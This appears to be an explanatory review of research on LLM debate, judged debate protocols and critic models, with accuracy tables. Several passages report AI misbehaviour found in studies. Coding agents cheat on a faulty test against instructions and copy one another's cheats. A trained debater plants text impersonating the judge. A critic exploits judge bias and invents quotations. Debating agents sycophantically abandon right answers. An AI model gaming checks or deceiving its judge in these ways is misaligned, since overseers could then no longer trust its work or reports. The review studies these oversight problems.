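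Longer debates strengthened the effect. After twelve rounds, between 94% and 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that only reflected. On the questions with a reference answer, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, by the same formula as the panels of judges, while three reflecting agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. The debate figure follows almost directly from the unanimity, because agents that always agree are always right or wrong together. A user therefore learns little from the second and third agents after a long debate.

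Debate increased agreement most on questions with no correct answer. With Qwen, it raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs and by 34 on questions of public policy. One of these questions is whether a school should separate pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the best and worst groups. Three agents that agree on this after a debate may have found a convincing argument, or they may have hidden a disagreement that the user would want to know about.

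### Collapses and corrections

Accuracy can change only a little even when debate changes many answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) therefore sorts debates into four groups by whether the majority answer was right at the start and at the end. A *collapse* is a change from a right majority answer to a wrong one, and a *correction* is the reverse. The table shows the paper's worked example, in which three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions.

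| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 146 | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Wrong at the start | 5 corrections | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, which looks as if almost nothing happened, but the majority changed between right and wrong on 11 questions.

The full set contains 6,925 debates, with 253 collapses. How often agents change their answers is a poor predictor of how often correct majorities collapse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers about equally often, but correct majorities collapsed 8.5% of the time with Llama and 2.2% with Sonnet.

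*Freezing* a debate, which means returning the majority of the first answers and ignoring everything after them, prevents collapses but also loses corrections. Li and colleagues measured both effects by replaying 6,525 saved debates between copies of four small open models. Freezing all of them would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 right answers, or 8.5 percentage points. Freezing would be worthwhile only for someone who considered a collapse at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

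There were many corrections partly because the first majority answer was often wrong. Qwen3-4B's, for example, was right on only 45% of the questions. Some corrections also came from ties. If three agents gave three different answers, the scoring program picked the first in alphabetical order, and it counted a correction if the debate later settled on the right one.

Freezing only the risky debates would be better, but nobody in these studies found a reliable way to identify them. Of the 253 collapses, 149 began in the first round of debate, but early changes of majority also led to corrections. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, a rule that kept the original majority whenever it changed in the first round prevented 74 collapses but also blocked 56 corrections. All the benefit came from four model set-ups that were especially prone to collapse. In the others, the rule prevented no collapses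 and blocked seven corrections. Li and colleagues also tuned a rule based on how easily each model changed its answer under pressure before the debate, and the best version never froze any debates.

### A gain over three answers, a tie with nine

The net gain of 553 right answers and the comparison of 23 models, in which debate did no better than a vote over the same number of answers, can both be true because they use different baselines. The gain is measured against freezing, which leaves a vote over three answers, but the agents have given twelve answers by the end of a three-round debate. In the earlier example of samples that are each right 60% of the time, a vote over three is right 64.8% of the time and a vote over nine is right 73.3% of the time. A debate that was right 70% of the time would do better than the vote over three but worse than the vote over nine.

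Giving each agent a second attempt also helps, even without a debate. In the GPT-4o experiment of Hao and colleagues, the majority vote was right on 76.22% of the 4,900 questions when agents gave their first answers. This rose to 77.35% both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the debate corrected 107 majority answers, made 107 others wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

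Ties explain another part of the gain from debate. Li and colleagues let agents revise their answers privately, using the debate prompt with only their own previous response. When ties counted as wrong, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than debate in the twelve settings they tested. But if three agents answer 595, 805 and 665, and one of them is right, a random choice among the answers would be correct a third of the time. With partial credit for such ties, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points in favour of private revision. In small groups, debate may help largely by getting agents to settle on an answer. A vote over more answers also has fewer ties. The researchers say they haven't settled how debate compares with a single agent given the same amount of computation.

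In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) used larger teams and added another control. Ten copies of a small model answered in three rounds. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' responses. In one control, agents revised their answers alone, and in the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. If debate helps because of what the other agents write about the question, it should do better than both controls.

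| Questions | Model | One agent | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Academic | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Academic | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
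| Academic | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Agents that debated scored lower than agents that revised their answers alone in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In five of the six comparisons, agents that debated also scored lower than agents that read unrelated text. That text contained nothing about the question they had to answer, though it was coherent reasoning and so may have helped them with arithmetic or formatting.

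On the arithmetic problems, debating Qwen agents corrected wrong answers 18.8% of the time and gave up right answers only 6.9% of the time. The controls suggest that many of the agents that corrected themselves would have done so anyway, so these rates alone don't show that the debates were useful. Ministral agents did much worse, giving up right answers on the same problems 70% of the time.

In most of these debates, agents followed the most common answer from the previous round, up to 85.5% of the time for Qwen on academic questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this sycophancy, but the measure also counts cases where the majority was right. The debates were also a limited test of whether agents can persuade each other, because the program cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which may have removed the step that would have convinced another agent.

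### Telling agents to be less agreeable

*Sycophancy* usually means that a model tells users what they want to hear. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, apply the term to agents that put harmony with one another above their task. They had another model rate how far each debater merely echoed the others, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with how often the debater abandoned a right answer. However, they had instructed the rating model to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so the two measures overlap by design.

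In a better test, the researchers used prompts to set how agreeable each agent was, with eight levels from a "troublemaker" that is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if that makes its answers less accurate. They tried every pairing. Two strong peacemakers usually did worst, and the best pairs often combined the two types, but the gains were small. On common-sense questions, the best pairing of two Qwen3-32B agents scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% for a pair without these prompts and 85.5% for a single agent that didn't debate.

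In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it, but this didn't work either. The agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. Agents whose answer no other agent shared were the most likely to change it. In these debates, changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right, the reverse of the result in the comparison of 23 models. Wynn and colleagues used three small models from 2023 and 2024, and mixed strong agents with weak ones, which may explain the difference. With one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents, accuracy on academic questions fell from 40% before the debate to 28% after it.

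A more targeted prompt had the same problem as freezing. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and prompted the top fifth to think independently. Among those agents, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points when given to agents that were right but likely to give in, but the researchers needed the answer key to pick those agents.

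### Larger models, and conduct as well as answers

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, answering multiple-choice or arithmetic questions. It is uncertain how much of it applies to the strongest models of late 2026, or to open-ended work where agents could check one another's claims. Stronger models may collapse less often. Li and colleagues recorded one collapse in 200 debates each for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. Reasoning doesn't eliminate collapses, which occurred, along with corrections, in all eleven of their tests with reasoning models. Both collapses and corrections became rarer when they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium.

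One large study does use newer models and a different kind of task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see whether they copy one another's cheating. The agents had to write code to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. An agent could be honest, by submitting correct code that failed that test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

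When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The cheating agents wrote their own code rather than just pasting what they had read.

Approval explains part of the copying. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied, and another experiment suggests why. An AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one of them. No correct solution could pass the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed the agents a way to pass it.

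Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours and none of it was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't always last, and on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating rates also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

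Open objection reduced cheating more than rejection did. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. But the warning had to come before the cheat was approved. Once the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after reading the warning.

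## Opposing sides before a judge

Unlike agents in a discussion among equals, agents in a judged debate don't have to agree. They argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other attacks it, and a judge weaker than the agents decides. The organisers may assign the sides or let the agents choose. This format removes the pressure to follow a majority, but the judge has to pick the better side on a question it may not be able to answer alone.

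### The rules of the game

In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has no argument left that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the agents considered decisive, not a full comparison of the two places. An agent can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, whereas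 competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered.

All this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, a false statement gives the opponent an easy win, and each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues think this needs testing in each setting. Both agents in their game may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, but in their experiment they assigned one to lie to see whether honesty would win. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing six pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge was right only 74.4% of the time.

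After training with this game, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, in which case the user sees none of the objections that shaped it. Anyone who wants to see the disagreement has to run the debate on the question they are asking.

### What the theory assumes

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If *H* is the judge and *q* the question, Alice can win when

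$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts her side. With perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes.

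Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the first number. She then claims one prime in the pair 9 and 10 and one in the pair 11 and 12, and Bob challenges the first pair. Alice then claims that 9 is prime, and the judge only needs to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. For the primes up to a million, about 20 such steps are enough.

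The argument works only if the judge gets the last small claim right and the agents play perfectly. Bob must know at every step which half contains the lie, so in this example he must be able to count the primes himself. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original framework assumed an honest agent able to simulate an exponential number of steps. No real model can do that, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They also worried about human judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

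### One adviser or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) measured what an opponent adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert. The expert argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that a person who questions one model before deciding whether to accept its answer is in much the same position as the judge. But most chatbots don't set out to defend a wrong answer half the time, so this form of consultancy is a worst case and an easy baseline for debate to beat.

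Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, while 52% of the errors in consultancies came from experts who obscured the relevant evidence. More skilful experts should therefore make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, however, judges did equally well with both methods.

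Two studies from 2022 had found no benefit from debates of one or two turns. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed their different result to longer debates, a judge with no access to the story, and the judge's freedom to ask questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models also helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from them. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton found smaller and less consistent gains on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage for a judge who couldn't look for it.

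### A critic for a judge who can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps when the judge has nothing to look up but may struggle to check an answer. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued accordingly. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, *open consultancy*, the first model defended its solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it would have rejected.

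The study scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
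|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain in the first pairing by half, to 7.3 points. Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. A critic gives the judge something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program fails.

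Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and both failed in the last two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. But anyone planning to use a critic can test both conditions in advance on questions with known answers.

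The exchange of arguments added little. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with judges of the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts in the three successful pairings. Their scores were also within three points of the critic's. A user who already trusted the critic could therefore have skipped the judge, although the purpose of a judge is to avoid having to trust either side.

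### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the statement that the policy dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

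The five human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with the false general belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while in the consultancy experiment it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain could be a return towards the average. Confidence was still informative, since participants who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

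Language models were the judges in over 40 further experiments. The table shows how accurate some of these judges were when they weren't told what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
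| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant. After the debate, all the models except Gemma were far more accurate than people, although the paper's title makes them sound like worse judges. The models probably knew most of the facts from their training, so debate could add little to their knowledge, while a fluent false argument could make them less accurate.

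The researchers gave model judges false beliefs by writing those beliefs into the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that never changes its view may just be following the first instruction.

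Using several judges improved accuracy more for people than for models. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy further. For panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, neither kind of vote significantly improved accuracy, and requiring consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%.

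The two studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Elasky and colleagues compared judges with and without a critic, on tasks where the judge could test an objection. Carro and colleagues compared judges before and after a debate about facts, where a judge who doesn't know the answer can only compare two confident speeches. Their debaters had to disagree, so one of the two speeches was always wrong. Model judges seem to benefit when a critic finds something they missed and can confirm. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why their human judges gained more than models that already knew the answers.

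### Training agents to win

These experiments used existing models without training them to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The same model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes accepted it, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

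Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By about a third of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for training with the answer key. It also stayed near its peak, which is more important because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

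Debate training made the answers more accurate, but it also made the critic less honest, as Bob learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, his critiques grew longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of Bob's prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything, because his reward depended on the judge rejecting Alice's answer. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem.

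### Defending an answer without holding it

Assigning an agent a side makes its objections less informative as well as insincere. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong, and a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. When this critic objects, the answer is wrong 77% of the time. An assigned opponent objects to every answer, so when it objects, the answer is wrong 30% of the time, and the user can learn only from the content of the objection.

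Letting agents choose their side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, five times each. They kept the 145 on which every model's position stayed the same under rewording, and treated that position as the model's belief. Each model then read a description of a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and chose a side to defend. A model that had put duty before retribution, for instance, would read about a vindictive judge. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, didn't play these characters and had instructions to be objective.

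The models persuaded this judge more often when they argued for their own earlier position. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder. But models with similar training often share moral views, so the judge may have leaned towards the same positions from the start. However, when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own position more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. An assigned advocate can evidently write a good case, which helps a reader who wants the best argument for the other side, but the quality of the writing is a poor guide to which position the model would take on its own.

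The judge favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's statement before replying. The later study with human judges avoided this by having both sides write their statements for each round without seeing each other's.

Research on human groups suggests that assigned and authentic dissent also affect listeners differently. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who really held a minority view with people assigned to play devil's advocate. Authentic dissenters led the others to produce more solutions, and more original ones. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of further support for the view they already held. Perhaps it is easier to dismiss someone who is playing a part. These studies involved only people, so they don't show how users react to a language model, but they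 are a reason to tell users whether a model was assigned its objection or arrived at it freely.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even a sincere and capable opponent may be unable to refute a lie. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*) ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that had to contain an error neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

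Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. In the game of counting primes, Bob could always point to the half that contained the lie. Here the honest debater knows that there is a lie but can't tell which half contains it.

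This example is too simple to fool a careful judge, who could see that searching for factors is much harder than running the test. In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments looked more alike. A dishonest debater can choose a plausible subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the main answer were wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat the process. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected many false ones to build on.

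If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, checking 20 at random finds the error only 2% of the time. One debater says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake, but the judge would hear the same claims if the argument were right and the objector dishonest. Any general policy of trusting or distrusting long arguments will therefore lead the judge to accept some false ones or reject some true ones.

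### Betting on where the flaw is

The doubly-efficient debate of 2024 avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. That gives up much of the advantage of debate, which was to settle a large question by examining a small part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep that advantage by changing what the opponent has to do. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

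1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one estimate that she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until the judge can decide the last one directly.

In each round, the judge also checks whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous one. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that Alice gains points if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she didn't. The number of points at stake grows every round. If it triples, from 3 to 9 to 27, winning the third round outweighs losing the first two, so an honest Alice can still come out ahead if Bob lies at first and is caught late.

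Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. To gain from this, Alice would have to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. She doesn't know, so her expected reward is about zero, less than she would have got for an honest argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

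Some true arguments also lose, because an argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps and all of them must hold. If each is 99.9% certain, the conclusion is about 90% certain, but if Bob puts each step at 99%, it falls to 37%. Alice would struggle to show that any one estimate is wrong. Now suppose a claim rests on five independent pieces of evidence and holds if at least three are sound. Lowering the probability of each from 90% to 85% lowers the certainty of the conclusion only from 99% to 97%. The protocol accepts the second kind of argument and tends to reject the first, even when it is correct. Without stability, the protocol may fail to recognise a true answer, but it still avoids rewarding false ones.

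The original proof had an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

In a 2025 reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes admired the formal work but didn't think it should change anyone's view of how serious obfuscation is. The protocol doesn't solve the examples from the physics debates, and it excludes any argument in which small errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be right. It is unclear how many important questions have a stable argument. Irving agreed, and added that most experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem.

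The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model roughly do. A stronger Alice could steer the argument into areas where Bob's estimates are poor. The proof also doesn't cover a less accurate but more independent opponent, which might catch errors that a copy would share. Irving conceded that the method can fail if human judges are biased in a consistent direction, even when both debaters play exactly as the theory says.

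## A separate critic for the actor's work

A critic can send its objections directly to the agent that did the work, without a judge. In the simplest pipeline, the actor writes a solution, the critic accepts it or rejects it with reasons, and the actor revises a rejected solution once. If the critic rejects a total of 805 for the gem problem, the actor can redo the sum, make a new mistake, or send back 805 again.

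The critic can improve the result only through the actor, so accuracy depends on both of them. Let *a* be the share of solutions that are right before the review. The critic rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones, and the actor repairs a share *g* of those. The critic also rejects a share *f* of the right ones, and the actor spoils a share *h* of those. Accuracy after the review is then

$$a' = a + (1-a)\,d\,g - a\,f\,h$$

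Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and the critic rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones and 12 of the 60 right ones. An actor that revises readily after criticism might repair ten answers and spoil six, leaving 64 right. An actor that rarely revises might repair five and spoil one, also leaving 64. The final accuracy doesn't show how the actor responded to the critic, or that the critic rejected a fifth of the right answers.

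Developers can give a critic a fresh context, use a different model for it, or train it for the role. People often confuse these choices because they tend to make several at once. If someone pastes a solution into a new conversation with another company's model and gets a better review, the new context, the new model, or both may have helped.

### A fresh context

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model treats an error differently when it appears in the model's own reply. In one example, the user's message contains both the question of what 1 + 1 is and the answer 3, and the model points out the mistake. In the other version, Tsui put the same wrong answer into the model's turn and let the model continue. It ended its reply without a correction. Tsui calls this difference the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

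$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right in the end} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message, but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. The problems ranged from trivial questions to mathematical solutions containing real mistakes by language models. The models could correct many of these errors when they appeared in a user's message, so lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

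This is good evidence that it matters whose turn an error appears in, but it isn't quite a test of self-review, because nobody asked the model to check anything. When the error was in its own turn, the model had to correct it partway through that turn, whereas a user who asks "is that right?" starts a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who seems to have written the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

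The blind spot is also much smaller in reasoning models, and in some cases negative. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because phrases such as "wait" or "hold on" are absent from most of the examples used to train ordinary chat models but common in examples from reasoning models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of longer reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76%. The figure of 64.5% therefore probably overstates the problem for the strongest models of late 2026, which usually reason at length.

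The main experiment used errors from other sources, but Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as if they came from a user. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. This figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to open a new conversation, and it suggests a real but modest benefit.

Song compared actual requests for a review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, 150 in all, and then reviewed them under four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the review found, and F1 combines the two.

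| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

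The first version of Song's paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but its tests used only the first of three runs. Song later corrected this by averaging over the runs. The fresh session was then significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single same-session review. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files and Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. With that run included, the fresh session would still have beaten every alternative, so the correction depends heavily on the exclusion.

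Even the remaining lead looks unreliable, because it had disappeared by the third run. Over the three runs, the fresh session scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%, while the second review in the same session scored 18.7%, 22.5% and 23.9%. The model also reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one. English may have helped the model, but it may also have lowered its score, because the scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

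Starting a new session is still a sensible precaution because it takes so little effort, but it adds no information, as Song's own paper illustrates. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found ten more, all involving references, including wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 reference entries. Even so, the first version credited Tsui with figures that don't appear in Tsui's paper, a mistake Song found by checking the citations against their sources.

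### A different model

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tested what changing the model adds by having three critics review the same solutions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. The critics were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Each critic saw only the problem and the last part of the solution, so self-review had a fresh context here too.

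| Outcome | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed from wrong to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected but left unchanged | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers after the review | 58 | 64 | 52 |

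Self-review corrected nine wrong answers and made three right answers wrong, which raised the number of right answers from 52 to 58 out of 100. Review by gpt-oss-20b corrected twelve and made none wrong, which raised it from 52 to 64. Only the gain from gpt-oss-20b's review is statistically significant. The difference between 58 and 64 isn't (p = 0.238), so 100 problems are too few to show that review by the other model works better than self-review.

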